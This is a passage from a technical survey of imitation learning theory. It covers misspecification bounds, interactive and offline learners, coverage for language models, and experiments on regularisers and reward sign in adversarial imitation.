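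A bound on forward KL still limits the imitation gap, through Pinsker's inequality, $D_{TV}\le\sqrt{KL/2}$. This gives a total variation of at most 0.15 for Policy B and 0.34 for Policy A, while the actual values are 0.04 and 0.0001. A learner can therefore have a poor forward KL and still behave almost exactly like the expert, if its errors are concentrated in a few very unlikely trajectories.

### Smooth policies in continuous control

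Robots choose forces and angles from a continuous range, and designers often restrict them to smooth, deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner restricted in this way can make larger errors in use than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. This can happen even if the expert is itself smooth and deterministic and the system damps disturbances exponentially quickly. The result covers every algorithm that learns only from the expert's recordings.

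A small machine of our own design illustrates the mechanism. Its state consists of two numbers, $p$ and $q$, and the controller chooses $u$:

$$p_{t+1}=-0.5\,q_t+w_t,\qquad q_{t+1}=p_t+1.1\,s\,q_t+u_t.$$

Here $w_t$ is a random push, and $s$ is a fixed property of the machine, either +1 or −1. With $u=0$ the machine is stable for either value of $s$, and the effect of a push eventually shrinks by about 30% per step. The expert knows $s$ and sets $u=-p-1.1\,s\,q$, which returns $q$ to zero in one step. If every demonstration starts at $q=0$, then $q$ stays at zero, so the recordings show only that $u=-p$ and look the same for both values of $s$.

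Now let a learner imitate these recordings with a small error $\eta_t$. Because its policy is smooth, near $q=0$ it is approximately $u=-p+\kappa q$, with a slope $\kappa$ that the data do not determine. Substituting this into the machine's equation gives

$$q_{t+1}=(1.1\,s+\kappa)\,q_t+\eta_t.$$

For any $\kappa$, the multiplier on $q$ has absolute value at least 1.1 for one of the two signs. On the machine with that sign, an error of 0.001 grows to at least 0.12 after 50 steps and would reach at least 14 after 100 if the linear approximation still held. The machine is stable both on its own and under the expert's controller, but the learner's imitation of that controller makes it unstable.

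This is consistent with the horizon-free bound of Foster and colleagues, even though the class contains the expert. Their argument is based on how often the learner and expert take different actions. With continuous actions, a deterministic learner that is off by a millionth still takes a different action at every step, so the probability of disagreement is 1 and the bound gives no guarantee.

Simchowitz and colleagues identify several kinds of policy that can escape the exponential growth, and the small machine shows how:

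- A policy with memory can watch how $q$ changes after its first small error, work out $s$ and then correct as the expert would. A policy that commits to several actions in advance, known as action chunking, can instead let the machine's own stability damp the error.
- A random policy can toss a coin at each step to choose between $\kappa=1.1$ and $\kappa=-1.1$. For either machine, one choice erases the existing error and the other multiplies it by 2.2 in size. An error of 0.001 grows past 1 only after nine bad tosses in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 512.
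- A deterministic policy can imitate the coin by switching rapidly between the two slopes as $q$ changes, but then it is no longer smooth.

The random policy matches the expert exactly at $q=0$ because its randomness affects only states that don't appear in the recordings. It succeeds because it is random, which the expert is not. Restricting the learner to policies of the same form as the expert therefore makes the problem realisable, but may exclude the policies that imitate most safely.

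Better recordings can also solve the problem. If the demonstrations include even a few states where $q$ is not zero, the learner can infer $s$ from the expert's corrections. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore make an exception for experts whose demonstrations are sufficiently spread out. A designer can collect such demonstrations by nudging the robot while the expert controls it and recording how the expert recovers.

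### Using the bounds in practice

Most of these guarantees depend on $\Delta$, which a designer usually doesn't know. When the expert is a model that supplies its probabilities, the designer can at least measure the trained learner's distance directly. Expanding the square in the definition of Hellinger distance gives

$$D_H^2(P_E,P_\pi)=2-2\,\mathbb{E}_{P_E}\!\left[\sqrt{P_\pi/P_E}\right],$$

so the designer only has to average the square root of the probability ratio over fresh recordings of the expert. The estimate has a standard error of at most 0.02 with 10,000 recordings. This is precise enough to reveal a large difference, but not to distinguish distances of 0.0002 and 0.002. Human experts supply no such probabilities, so for them this check is unavailable.

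Average log-loss on held-out demonstrations is a less reliable guide to performance on a long task. In the two-policy example, the policy with the better score fails 400 times more often. Running complete episodes and counting failures would reveal the difference. If the gap stops shrinking with more demonstrations but falls when the designer enlarges the policy class, misspecification is the likely cause. Measuring the gap at several episode lengths can then show whether errors compound on the task.

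A large bound is not evidence that a learner will fail. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of misspecification may be too pessimistic when the reward has a known structure. The classical bound allows a gap of 10 for a car that can return to the road at once, when the actual gap is 0.1. Designers who know how easily their system recovers from a mistake can obtain a much tighter bound.

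## Worst-case bounds when the learner can act or query the expert

Unlike a learner with only recordings, one that can run its policy and ask the expert about the states it reaches can measure its own mistakes. Suppose it disagrees with a deterministic expert in a fraction $\epsilon$ of its own steps, and one wrong action loses at most $u$ when the expert takes over afterwards. Then

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\le H u\,\epsilon.$$

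For the car that returns to the road immediately ($u=1$, $H=100$, $\epsilon=0.001$), the gap is at most 0.1, while the classical bound for recordings gives 10.

This bound takes $\epsilon$ as given. If the policy class doesn't contain the expert, the learner has to find a policy that does well on the states it visits itself. The search can be very resource-intensive, and some search methods never succeed.

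### When the expert's advice does not guide the search

Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, construct a task where the class contains a policy as good as the expert, but finding it can take as many queries as there are policies. The task is like moving through a building where each left or right turn leads to a different room. After $H-2$ turns, the agent is in one of many rooms, exactly one of which is special. In the special room, pressing the correct one of two buttons earns 1 and pressing the other earns nothing. From every other room, the agent moves at random to one of $2^H$ final rooms, each with its own correct button, also worth 1.

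The expert knows the correct button in every final room, so it earns 1 whichever way it turns. If the learner asks how good each turn is, the expert rates them all equally. Each policy in the learner's class makes a fixed list of $H-1$ turns, then presses the left button in whichever final room it reaches. One policy reaches the special room, where left is correct, and earns 1. If left is correct in half of the final rooms, almost all the other policies earn 0.5.

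To find the good list, the learner has to test the rooms one by one. With $H=41$ there are about a trillion lists. Learning the correct buttons in the final rooms instead would take just as long. If the class contained the expert, the known algorithm AggreVaTe would need queries in proportion to $\log|\Pi|$. For an error of 0.25 in this task, that is about three million queries, ignoring constants. Jia and colleagues sketch the proof of the lower bound but omit the formal information-theoretic part.

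*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the theorem and stresses that the best policy in the class has the same expected return as the expert, even though the class does not contain the expert. Learning is still difficult because the expert's advice about the turns relies on its skill in the final rooms, so the advice is useless to a learner without that skill.

Some large classes are easier to search. Jia and colleagues measure difficulty by *spanning capacity*, the largest number of state–action pairs that the class's policies can reach at one step in any deterministic environment. In the building, the spanning capacity equals the number of policies. In a class where each policy presses a button in exactly one state and does nothing elsewhere, the policies can reach at most $H+1$ pairs at any step, however many states and policies there are. A learner that observes rewards can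 search this class efficiently without an expert.

### Why a learner may need to leave its class

In round $n$ of DAgger or a similar method, the learner runs a policy $\pi_n$ and the expert labels the states that it visits. Let $F_n(\pi)$ be the fraction of those states on which a policy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert. The learner's *regret* after $N$ rounds is

$$\sum_{n=1}^N F_n(\pi_n)-\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_{n=1}^N F_n(\pi).$$

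If regret grows more slowly than $N$, the learner's average error approaches that of the best single policy, measured on the same states. Li and Zhang (2022) proved in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* that no learner restricted to policies in its class can guarantee this slower growth in general.

A small example shows why. An episode has 11 steps and starts at a fork, where the expert goes left. On the left road, the expert steers right at every later step. On the right road, it steers left. The policy class contains only "always left" and "always right". When run, "always left" disagrees with the expert on 10 of the 11 steps, and "always right" disagrees on all 11. Yet each policy does well on the states that the other visits, where "always right" is wrong on 1 step in 11 and "always left" is never wrong.

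Whatever sequence of policies the learner runs, the error rates of the two fixed policies on the collected states add up to 1, so one of the two policies has an error rate of at most 0.5. The learner's error rate is at least 10/11, so its regret grows indefinitely, by at least about 0.41 per round.

Li and Zhang's remedy is a *mixed policy*, which draws a new policy from the class at every step. If it draws "always left" with probability 0.55 in the example, it disagrees with the expert half the time. Each fixed policy also disagrees half the time on the states the mixed policy visits, so the regret is zero. Drawing one policy for a whole episode would not help, because every episode would still go as badly as before.

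A mixed policy's error on a fixed set of states is a weighted average of the errors of the policies it mixes. Li and Zhang can therefore find good weights with standard methods for linear problems, and they need about $1/\varepsilon^2$ expert labels to reach an average regret of $\varepsilon$. Their efficient algorithms require a set of states such that any two policies in the class differ on at least one of them. Li and Zhang (2023) remove that condition in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, but the algorithm in that paper needs samples from a distribution that covers the states well.

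Low regret still leaves misspecification error. Li and Zhang bound the expected gap by

$$H u\left(\text{Bias}+\frac{\text{regret}}{N}\right),$$

where Bias is the error rate of the best fixed policy on the least favourable mixture of states the learner might collect. More rounds reduce only the regret term. In the fork example Bias is 0.5, and the mixed policy does indeed take the wrong action half the time. The learner could aim for a stricter kind of regret that compares it with the best policy for each round separately, which can make Bias smaller. But Li and Zhang show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm of their type can achieve it.

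### Practising without an expert on call

Some learners have only recordings of the expert but know the environment or can practise in it. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues first consider a learner that knows the environment's dynamics exactly, so it can calculate how often each policy would visit each state and take each action. For every pair of policies, their algorithm STILE (Scheffé Tournament Imitation Learning) finds the set of state–action pairs that one policy produces more often than the other. It then compares each policy's frequencies on these sets with those in the recordings, and selects the policy whose largest mismatch is smallest.

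With $N$ recorded state–action pairs and a discount $\gamma$ on later rewards, STILE guarantees

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\|d_\pi-d_E\|_1+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the occupancy measure scaled to sum to one and $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays the role of the horizon. The 3 comes from the triangle inequality. The distance from the selected policy to the expert is at most its distance to the closest policy in the class plus that policy's distance to the expert. The set that separates the selected policy from the closest one bounds the first part by two mismatches with the data. Apart from sampling error, neither exceeds the closest policy's distance from the expert.

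If $\gamma=0.99$ and the closest policy in the class is at a distance of 0.001 from the expert, the gap is at most 0.3 with unlimited data. But STILE compares policies in pairs, and a million policies form about 500 billion pairs, so it is unusable for neural networks.

STILE is consistent with the lower bound of Jia and colleagues. A learner that knew the dynamics could identify the special room immediately, because it is the only one that doesn't lead to the final rooms. STILE's guarantee also gives no useful bound in that task if the expert turns at random, because every list of choices is then almost as far from the expert as possible.

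For learners that must discover the dynamics by practice, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues introduce a condition called *reward-agnostic policy completeness*. Let $A_r^\pi(s,a)$ be the *advantage* of an action: how much more return it earns than $\pi$'s usual choice, under reward $r$, if $\pi$ makes all later choices. The completeness error is

$$\epsilon_\Pi=\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\ r\in\mathcal R}\left(\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\max_a A_r^\pi(s,a)\Big]-\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[A_r^\pi(s,a)\big]\right),$$

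with $s$ drawn from the states that the expert visits. It measures how much of the best possible one-step improvement the class cannot deliver, for the least favourable policy and reward. A class can lack the expert and still have a small $\epsilon_\Pi$, if its actions are nearly as good as the best ones.

Their algorithm GUITAR (Guiding Imitators with Arbitrary Resets) repeats two steps:

1. It moves the learned reward a little towards one under which the expert outscores the policies found so far.
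2. It improves the policy backwards from the last decision. For each step, it places the learner in recorded states from that point in the episode and chooses the policy in the class with the highest average advantage there, given the policies already chosen for later steps.

Starting from recorded states saves the learner from having to find them by exploration, which can take exponentially many attempts. With unlimited expert data, $n$ rounds and a policy-search error of $\varepsilon$, the policies satisfy on average

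$$J(\pi_E)-J(\bar\pi)\le H\epsilon_\Pi+H^2\varepsilon+H\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal R|}{n}}.$$

The term $H\epsilon_\Pi$ comes from misspecification and remains no matter how long the learner trains. More practice reduces $H^2\varepsilon$, and more rounds reduce the last term, which comes from learning the reward. For $H=100$, $\epsilon_\Pi=0.01$, $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and a million candidate rewards, the first two terms each equal 1, and the last falls to 1 after about 138,000 rounds.

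Espinosa-Dice and colleagues emphasise that the misspecification term grows linearly with $H$ rather than quadratically. They treat any constant $\epsilon_\Pi$as good enough for this, but each step's reward is at most 1, so no gap can exceed $H$ and the bound is empty once $\epsilon_\Pi$ reaches 1. In the building with a randomly turning expert, the class cannot match the buttons in the final rooms, and $H\epsilon_\Pi$ is at least about 0.5. An arbitrary list of choices also has a gap of about 0.5, so GUITAR is not guaranteed to find the good list.

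### Starting from states the learner can reach

The expert's states are not always good ones for the learner to practise in. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but cannot reach that point. A robot may also reach the same state as a person but be unable to continue as the person would, for example when it has to insert a peg without a sense of touch.

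Suppose an expert reaches its goal over a narrow bridge. The learner falls off the bridge 90% of the time, but with practice it could take a detour and succeed 90% of the time. If all practice starts from the expert's states, the learner never practises the detour. When the backward search reaches the fork, it chooses the bridge, because the learner crosses it 10% of the time and an unpractised policy completes the detour perhaps 5% of the time. Adding starting points along the detour would raise the learner's success rate from 10% to 90%.

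The designer doesn't know the learner's best policy in advance, but may have recordings of a mediocre policy on the same kind of robot. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose adding states from these recordings to the learner's starting points. The benefit depends on a coefficient $C_B$, the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the best learner policy visits a state to how often the mediocre one does. Their maze and locomotion tests support the idea.

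The formal support is weaker because the paper's corollary defines $C_B$ using the best learner policy, while the lemma in the appendix uses the expert instead. If the expert visits states that no learner can reach, which is the case that motivates the proposal, the lemma's coefficient is infinite.

A learner that can't practise where it will be used could also be allowed to stop. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) proves guarantees for such a learner that weaken gradually as misspecification grows.

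### Good answers that the expert rarely gives

The long horizon causes much of the difficulty so far, but recorded data can fail even with a single decision. Zhang and colleagues treat a language model's whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as one action and compare the expert with $\pi^\star$, the policy in the class with the highest expected reward. Their *coverage coefficient* is

$$C_E=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_E(y\mid x)}.$$

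If the class contains an optimal expert, $\pi^\star$ can be the expert itself and $C_E=1$. Suppose instead that a strong model solves a type of problem with a short proof 99.9% of the time and a long proof 0.1% of the time, and that a small model can write only the long proof. Then $C_E=1{,}000$.

Zhang and colleagues prove that for any method that learns from recorded responses alone, there is a problem where both the expert and $\pi^\star$ are perfect and the learner's expected shortfall is at least of order

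$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{C_E\log|\Pi|}{N}\right).$$

Ignoring constants, a learner with a million policies may need about 14,000 demonstrations before its error falls at all when $C_E=1{,}000$, compared with about 14 when $C_E=1$. Almost every demonstration contains the short proof and gives no information about which of the learner's possible answers is correct.

A learner that can query the expert avoids the wait by writing its own answers and asking for their probabilities. It then maximises the average of a score $f(\pi_E(y\mid x))$, such as the logarithm. Whether this leads to high reward depends on what else the score favours. Zhang and colleagues split the score into three parts: the reward multiplied by a constant $\alpha>0$, an offset that depends only on the prompt, and a remainder $h$ that contains the expert's other preferences. Their *misspecification–reward alignment condition*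 requires that any policy scoring within $\varepsilon$ of $\pi^\star$ gains at most $\delta$ more than $\pi^\star$ from $h$. Subtracting the two policies' average scores then gives

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\pi)\le\frac{\varepsilon+\delta}{\alpha}.$$

The condition holds when the expert's score closely follows the reward, or when the expert has strong preferences about something the learner can't vary. For example, a preference for short answers does no harm if every successful policy in the class writes long ones.

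The earlier example with points on a plane, where only the vertical coordinate affects the reward, shows both outcomes. With the expert centred on (−2, 2) and a learner on $(m_x,m_y)$, the average log-probability under the expert is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac12\big((m_x+2)^2+(m_y-2)^2\big).$$

If the class fixes $m_x=0$, the horizontal term is the same for every policy, and the learner chooses $m_y=2$ and earns 0.977. If the class requires $m_x=m_y=m$, the score becomes $-(m^2+4)$, and the learner chooses $m=0$ and earns 0.5. That class also contains the policy $m=2$, which earns 0.977, but its score is 4 lower because it is too far to the right. Both classes have one free number, so simplicity doesn't explain the difference.

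Interaction doesn't explain the result either. All the distributions have the same spread, so forward and reverse KL are equal, and a learner with unlimited recordings would select the same two policies. The example shows that alignment matters, but the argument for interaction depends on the coverage bound.

Zhang and colleagues also bound how many queries the learner needs. This bound depends on coverage coefficients for the *base policy*, the learner before this training, instead of the expert's coverage coefficient $C_E$. If the base model already writes the correct long proof 10% of the time, these coefficients are 10. But the error in this guarantee falls as $1/\sqrt N$, while the limit for recordings falls as $1/N$. With scores between −10 and 10 and a target error of 0.1, the guarantee for queries improves on the limit for recordings only if $C_E$ is above about 10,000, ignoring constants.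 Queries may help even when $C_E$ is well below 10,000, but the two theorems don't prove it.

The alignment condition is also hard to check in advance because it depends on a reward that the learner never observes. Zhang and colleagues used benchmark scores to estimate it for trained models, and the expert with the smaller estimated bound produced the better learner.

### Reverse KL from recorded and live responses

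Liu and colleagues ask how close to the expert a learner can get in reverse KL. They vary two things separately. Either the expert or the learner writes the training responses, and at each token the expert reveals either its probabilities for the whole vocabulary (*full feedback*) or only its probability for the token actually written (*action feedback*). With $T$ responses, their guarantees have the form

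$$KL(P_{\hat\pi}\|P_E)\le C_{apx}\min_{\pi\in\Pi}KL(P_\pi\|P_E)+C_{est}\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{T}.$$

The table gives the best possible order of each factor. $B$ limits how unevenly a policy's reverse KL is spread over its trajectories. $B_\infty$ is stricter and requires that no policy in the class give any trajectory more than $e^{B_\infty}$ times the probability the expert gives it.

| Who writes the responses | Feedback | $C_{apx}$ | $C_{est}$ |
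|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Full | $B$ | $B$ |
| Learner | Full | $B$ | $B$ |
| Expert | Action | $B_\infty$ | $B_\infty$ |
| Learner | Action | not determined | at least $B_\infty m/\log(em)$ |

In the last row, $m$ is the smallest of the number of actions, the number of policies and $e^{B_\infty}$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a million policies and $B_\infty=20$, a learner that writes its own responses may need about 4,000 times as many responses as a learner that reads the expert's.

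For example, an expert might almost always answer a prompt with one particular code word out of 50,000. A learner that guesses words and asks for their probabilities needs about 25,000 guesses on average to find it. A single recording of the expert reveals it, and so does full feedback, which is why the data source makes no difference in the first two rows.

Matching those rows takes more care than standard training methods provide. Existing on-policy methods collect states by running the current policy and then choose a policy that agrees with the expert on those states. Liu and colleagues prove that this can keep a bad policy even when the class contains a nearly perfect one. Suppose the expert takes a main road and enters a side road with probability $e^{-50}$, and the class contains two policies:

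- The good policy takes the main road as the expert does, but would behave very differently from the expert on the side road, with a reverse KL of 100 there.
- The bad policy always takes the side road, at a reverse KL of 50, and then copies the expert perfectly.

The good policy almost never takes the side road, so its true reverse KL is practically zero. But if training starts with the bad policy, every episode goes down the side road. In those states the good policy has a loss of 100 and the bad one a loss of 50, so training keeps the bad policy and collects more of the same data. If training had started with the good policy, it would have kept that policy.

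The repair clips two quantities. Before scoring a candidate policy at a state, the algorithm multiplies its loss by

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{candidate's probability of the path so far}}{\text{running policy's probability of that path}}\right).$$

It also caps each policy's total loss on a trajectory at 1, as Liu and colleagues' method for recordings does. In the example, the good policy's loss on the side road is now multiplied by about $e^{-50}$, which makes it negligible. The bad policy's loss at the fork is 1 after the cap and counts in full, because every episode passes the fork. The algorithm gives each policy a weight, runs each with probability proportional to its weight, and lowers the weights of policies that compare badly. Here the good policy compares better in every episode, whichever policy is running.

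Liu and colleagues prove that this algorithm achieves the factor $B$, and that no learner with the best possible $C_{est}$ can achieve a factor of smaller order. With $B=100$, a class within 0.001 of the expert can still produce a learner about 0.1 away. The algorithm also has to keep a weight for every policy, which is impossible for a neural network, and Liu and colleagues leave a practical version to future work. The failure depends on picking the best-scoring policy outright in each round. A network that changes in small steps passes through intermediate policies, and some of these may take the main road.

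### Likeness and return need different data

Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning from recorded data can be much worse than querying the expert, while Liu and colleagues conclude that it can be as good or better. Both are right because they measure success differently and give the learner different information.

Suppose the policy class of the earlier small model, which can write only long proofs, contains two policies. The first always writes a correct long proof, which the expert writes with probability 0.001. The second always writes a flawed one, which the expert writes with probability 0.000001. Their reverse KL divergences from the expert are 6.9 and 13.8. Since $B$ is at least 13.8 here, either policy satisfies a guarantee that the learner gets within a factor of $B$ of the smallest distance, even though the first has reward 1 and the second has reward 0.

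The loss cap makes this worse. If the whole proof counts as one decision, both policies have a capped loss of 1, so the algorithm that is optimal for distance scores them equally, whereas ordinary reverse KL would select the correct proof. The cap protects a learner from misleading data when some policy is close to the expert, but when every policy is far away, it can remove useful differences in loss between them.

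The rest of the disagreement comes from differences in the feedback the learner gets. About 90% of datasets with 100 recorded proofs contain neither long proof, so a learner with only those texts has to guess. Two queries to the expert, one for each long proof, would remove the need to guess. Full feedback on a recorded prompt would too, if it covered every complete proof. In practice, a language model gives its probabilities one token at a time, so recordings show what it would write next only after text that it wrote itself.

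In the code word example, by contrast, the learner doesn't know what to ask about. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for queries doesn't ensure quick success there, because a base model that guesses uniformly has a coverage coefficient of 50,000. Their result favours queries when the base model already produces good answers fairly often. Recordings are more useful when the expert does something the learner would hardly ever try but can copy.

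Rohatgi and colleagues had already shown that recordings contain enough information to find a policy whose Hellinger distance from the expert is within a constant factor of the closest policy's. Zhang and colleagues take this to suggest that interaction is useful in practice for finding policies with higher reward, rather than policies that resemble the expert more.

### Classes of rewards and values

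If the goal is high return, the learner may not need a policy class that comes close to the expert. Joshi, Li and colleagues (*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, 2026) instead assume that the unknown reward belongs to a known class $\mathcal R$. They study single decisions where many answers may be correct, as with proofs or computer programs.

Maximum likelihood can fail badly in this setting. Suppose a question has 200 possible answers and two candidate marking schemes. The true scheme accepts answer 1 and answers 101 to 200, and the other accepts answers 1 to 100. The expert always gives answer 1. A natural policy class has one policy per scheme, which picks uniformly at random from the answers that scheme accepts. The true scheme's policy gives answer 1 with probability 1/101 and the other gives it with probability 1/100, so maximum likelihood selects the wrong policy however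 many demonstrations there are, and that policy is correct 1% of the time.

Joshi and colleagues construct a learner whose number of mistakes grows only as $\log|\mathcal R|$ when the expert is always correct. A simple voting rule has this property:

1. Give every scheme a weight of 1.
2. Answer each question with the answer whose accepting schemes have the largest total weight.
3. When the expert's answer arrives, discard the schemes that reject it, and double the weight of any remaining scheme that rejects the learner's answer.

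The schemes that accept the expert's answer never outweigh those that accept the learner's, so the total weight never rises. The true scheme's weight doubles with each mistake, so a learner with a million schemes makes at most 19 mistakes. This bound doesn't depend on the number of possible answers or on how the expert chooses among correct ones. In the example, the learner gives answer 1 from the start.

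This approach does not extend directly to longer tasks. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* proves that when a task has two decisions, even a learner that knows the reward exactly may need a number of interactions proportional to the number of states. The learner knows which states are good but still has to discover which actions lead to them.

The expert's *value function* $Q_E(s,a)$ contains this information. It gives the expected return after taking an action and letting the expert make all later choices. The imitation gap depends on the expert only through this function and its choices in the states that the learner visits:

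$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s_h\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_a\big(\pi_E(a\mid s_h)-\pi(a\mid s_h)\big)\,Q_E(s_h,a)\Big].$$

If two actions have the same value, it doesn't matter which one the learner prefers. The paper's algorithm, OVI (on-policy value-based imitation), uses this fact as it builds the policy one step at a time. It runs the steps already learned, asks the expert for an action in each state reached, and finds the value function in its class that scores the expert's actions highest relative to the learner's. It then shifts the learner towards actions with high value under that function, and repeats.

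OVI succeeds whenever its value-function class contains $Q_E$, even if no small policy class contains the expert. In a synthetic task built to have this property, OVI's imitation gap shrank much faster than DAgger's, while its total variation distance from the expert stayed constant. The paper also proves that recorded demonstrations can't replace the queries. Even when the class contains only two value functions, a learner without queries may need a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states, because value-based learners visit states that the expert does not.

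OVI's guarantee allows for nearly ten billion expert queries, ignoring constants and logarithms, when there are ten steps, two actions, a million value functions, a total reward of at most 1 and a target gap of 0.1. A variant reduces this to about 1.4 million queries but does not reduce the amount of practice.

Some cases that defeat a policy class also defeat a value class. In the building example from Jia and colleagues, the expert's values depend on the correct button in every final room. For a class that covers all the possibilities, the logarithm of its size exceeds a trillion when $H=41$. When only the expert can see which of two doors is good, the value of opening the left door depends on something the learner cannot see, so no function of the learner's observation equals $Q_E$.

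## Experiments that vary the regulariser

The derivations describe what a penalty does to a learner with unlimited data and perfect training. Real learners have neither, so a penalty can also change how well they learn from a few demonstrations and how reliably training finds a good policy. The experiments below vary the penalty and measure the return or, less often, the distance from the expert.

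### Penalties on the classifier

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks. In five tasks, the agent controlled a walking or running robot; in the other five, it controlled a robot hand that turned a pen, opened a door or hammered a nail. The demonstrator was a trained program in eight tasks and a person in two. Each learner received 11 demonstrations, with only every twentieth step kept.

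The researchers randomly chose the type and strength of the penalty, along with dozens of other settings such as learning rates and network sizes. They scored each agent by its average return over all of training, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. For each penalty they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly what a designer would get by trying 13 random configurations and keeping the best.

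All seven penalties apply to the classifier that supplies the learned reward:

| Penalty | Effect on the classifier | Strengths tried | Best strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | Caps how fast the output changes between nearby inputs | One fixed cap | – |
| Gradient penalty | Pulls that rate of change towards 0 or 1 | 0.1, 1, 10 | 1 |
| Weight decay | Shrinks the network's weights | 0.3 to 30 | 10 |
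| Dropout | Switches off random inputs and hidden units in training | Inputs 0–75%, hidden units 25–75% | 50% and 75% |
| Entropy bonus | Favours uncertain classifications | 0.0003 to 0.3 | About 0.03 |
| Mixup | Trains on blends of expert and learner data | 0.1, 0.4, 1 | 1 |
| Positive-unlabelled loss | Treats part of the learner's data as expert-like | 25%, 50%, 70% | 70% |

These regularisers differ from the quadratic penalties in the derivations. As Zhou and colleagues note, a quadratic penalty limits the size of the reward but does not necessarily make it change smoothly from one state to the next. The entropy bonus in the table also applies to the classifier's output, not the policy's choice of actions.

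Spectral normalisation did best overall, and gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay all did slightly worse, at about the same level. This surprised Orsini and colleagues, who had not seen dropout or weight decay used in adversarial imitation. Regularisation brought little or no improvement on the four easiest tasks. It mattered more for the humanoid robot and the robot hand, and more with human demonstrations than with program-generated ones.

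The ranking depends partly on the learning rate. Without a penalty, the classifier did best at a learning rate of 0.000001, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. Orsini and colleagues suspect that such slow training itself acts as a regulariser. An experiment that kept the classifier's learning rate high would therefore overstate the benefit of an explicit penalty. An earlier study with a single configuration concluded that one common kind of adversarial imitation needs a gradient penalty, but Orsini and colleagues got excellent results on its main tasks without any penalty.

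A smaller test gave a different ranking. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) applied penalty settings from Orsini and colleagues to GAIL on three simplified Atari games, with 10 demonstrations per game. They repeated the test with DAIL, which uses a different formula to turn the classifier's output into a reward. Scores are again scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

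| Penalty | GAIL, Asterix | GAIL, Breakout | GAIL, Space Invaders | GAIL, average | DAIL, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 1.44 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

Spectral normalisation, the best penalty in the 2021 study, is by far the worst for GAIL here. It does much better with DAIL's formula, so the cap on the classifier cannot fully explain its poor result with GAIL. Weight decay raises the score in Asterix and lowers it in the other two games. The tasks and the reinforcement-learning algorithm differ from those in the 2021 study, and the researchers reused the penalty strengths instead of tuning them for each game, so this is not a replication. But it shows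 that a penalty that helps on walking robots may not help on other tasks.

### The sign of the learned reward

A classifier's output $D$, its estimated probability that a state–action pair comes from the expert, can become a reward in several ways. GAIL uses $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative. Another option, $\log D$, is never positive. AIRL's reward, $\log D-\log(1-D)$, can have either sign.

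If every episode has the same length, adding a constant to the reward changes all returns equally and leaves the best policy the same. But if the learner can end an episode early, a positive constant rewards every extra step and a negative one penalises it. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* how this can prevent the learner from imitating the expert.

In their example, the expert moves from a first state to a second and then to the goal. The learner takes a detour, going back from the second state to the first and then repeating both steps to the goal. The best classifier gives $D=1/2$ for the first step, $2/3$ for the final step and 0 for the step back. GAIL's rewards for these steps are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. Ignoring discounting, the total reward is 1.79 for the expert's route and 2.48 for the detour, so maximising the reward does not remove the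 detour.

Negative rewards cause the opposite problem. Suppose an expert keeps a robot upright for 100 steps. A perfect copy has $D=1/2$ throughout, so with $\log D$ as the reward it receives −0.69 per step, or −69 in total. A learner that falls on the first step gets a higher total, −6.9, even if the classifier gives that action a 0.001 probability of being the expert's. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that GAIL with this reward fails to learn when an episode can end in several ways. AIRL's reward can also encourage the learner to end episodes quickly at the start of training, when the classifier easily recognises the learner and most rewards are negative.

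Kostrikov and colleagues fix this problem by treating the end of an episode as a state that continues, called an *absorbing state*, and learning a reward for it too. If every episode in the detour example lasts ten steps, the steps after the route ends are spent in the absorbing state. The expert spends eight steps there and the learner six, so the classifier gives the absorbing state a higher probability of coming from the expert, and each step there earns 0.85. The expert's route now earns 7.88 and the detour 6.59.

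Orsini and colleagues tested absorbing states on the five tasks where episodes vary in length and better behaviour makes them longer. GAIL's positive reward did much better than the others without absorbing states, but adding them removed its advantage, so much of its success had come from the bonus for surviving rather than from imitation. Chirra and colleagues did not fix the episode length in their games, and AIRL's reward did poorly there. They too suspect that mostly negative rewards taught the learner to end episodes early.

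Kostrikov and colleagues note that a reward with a suitable sign can produce good results without any expert demonstrations. A high return is therefore weak evidence of imitation in tasks where this happens.

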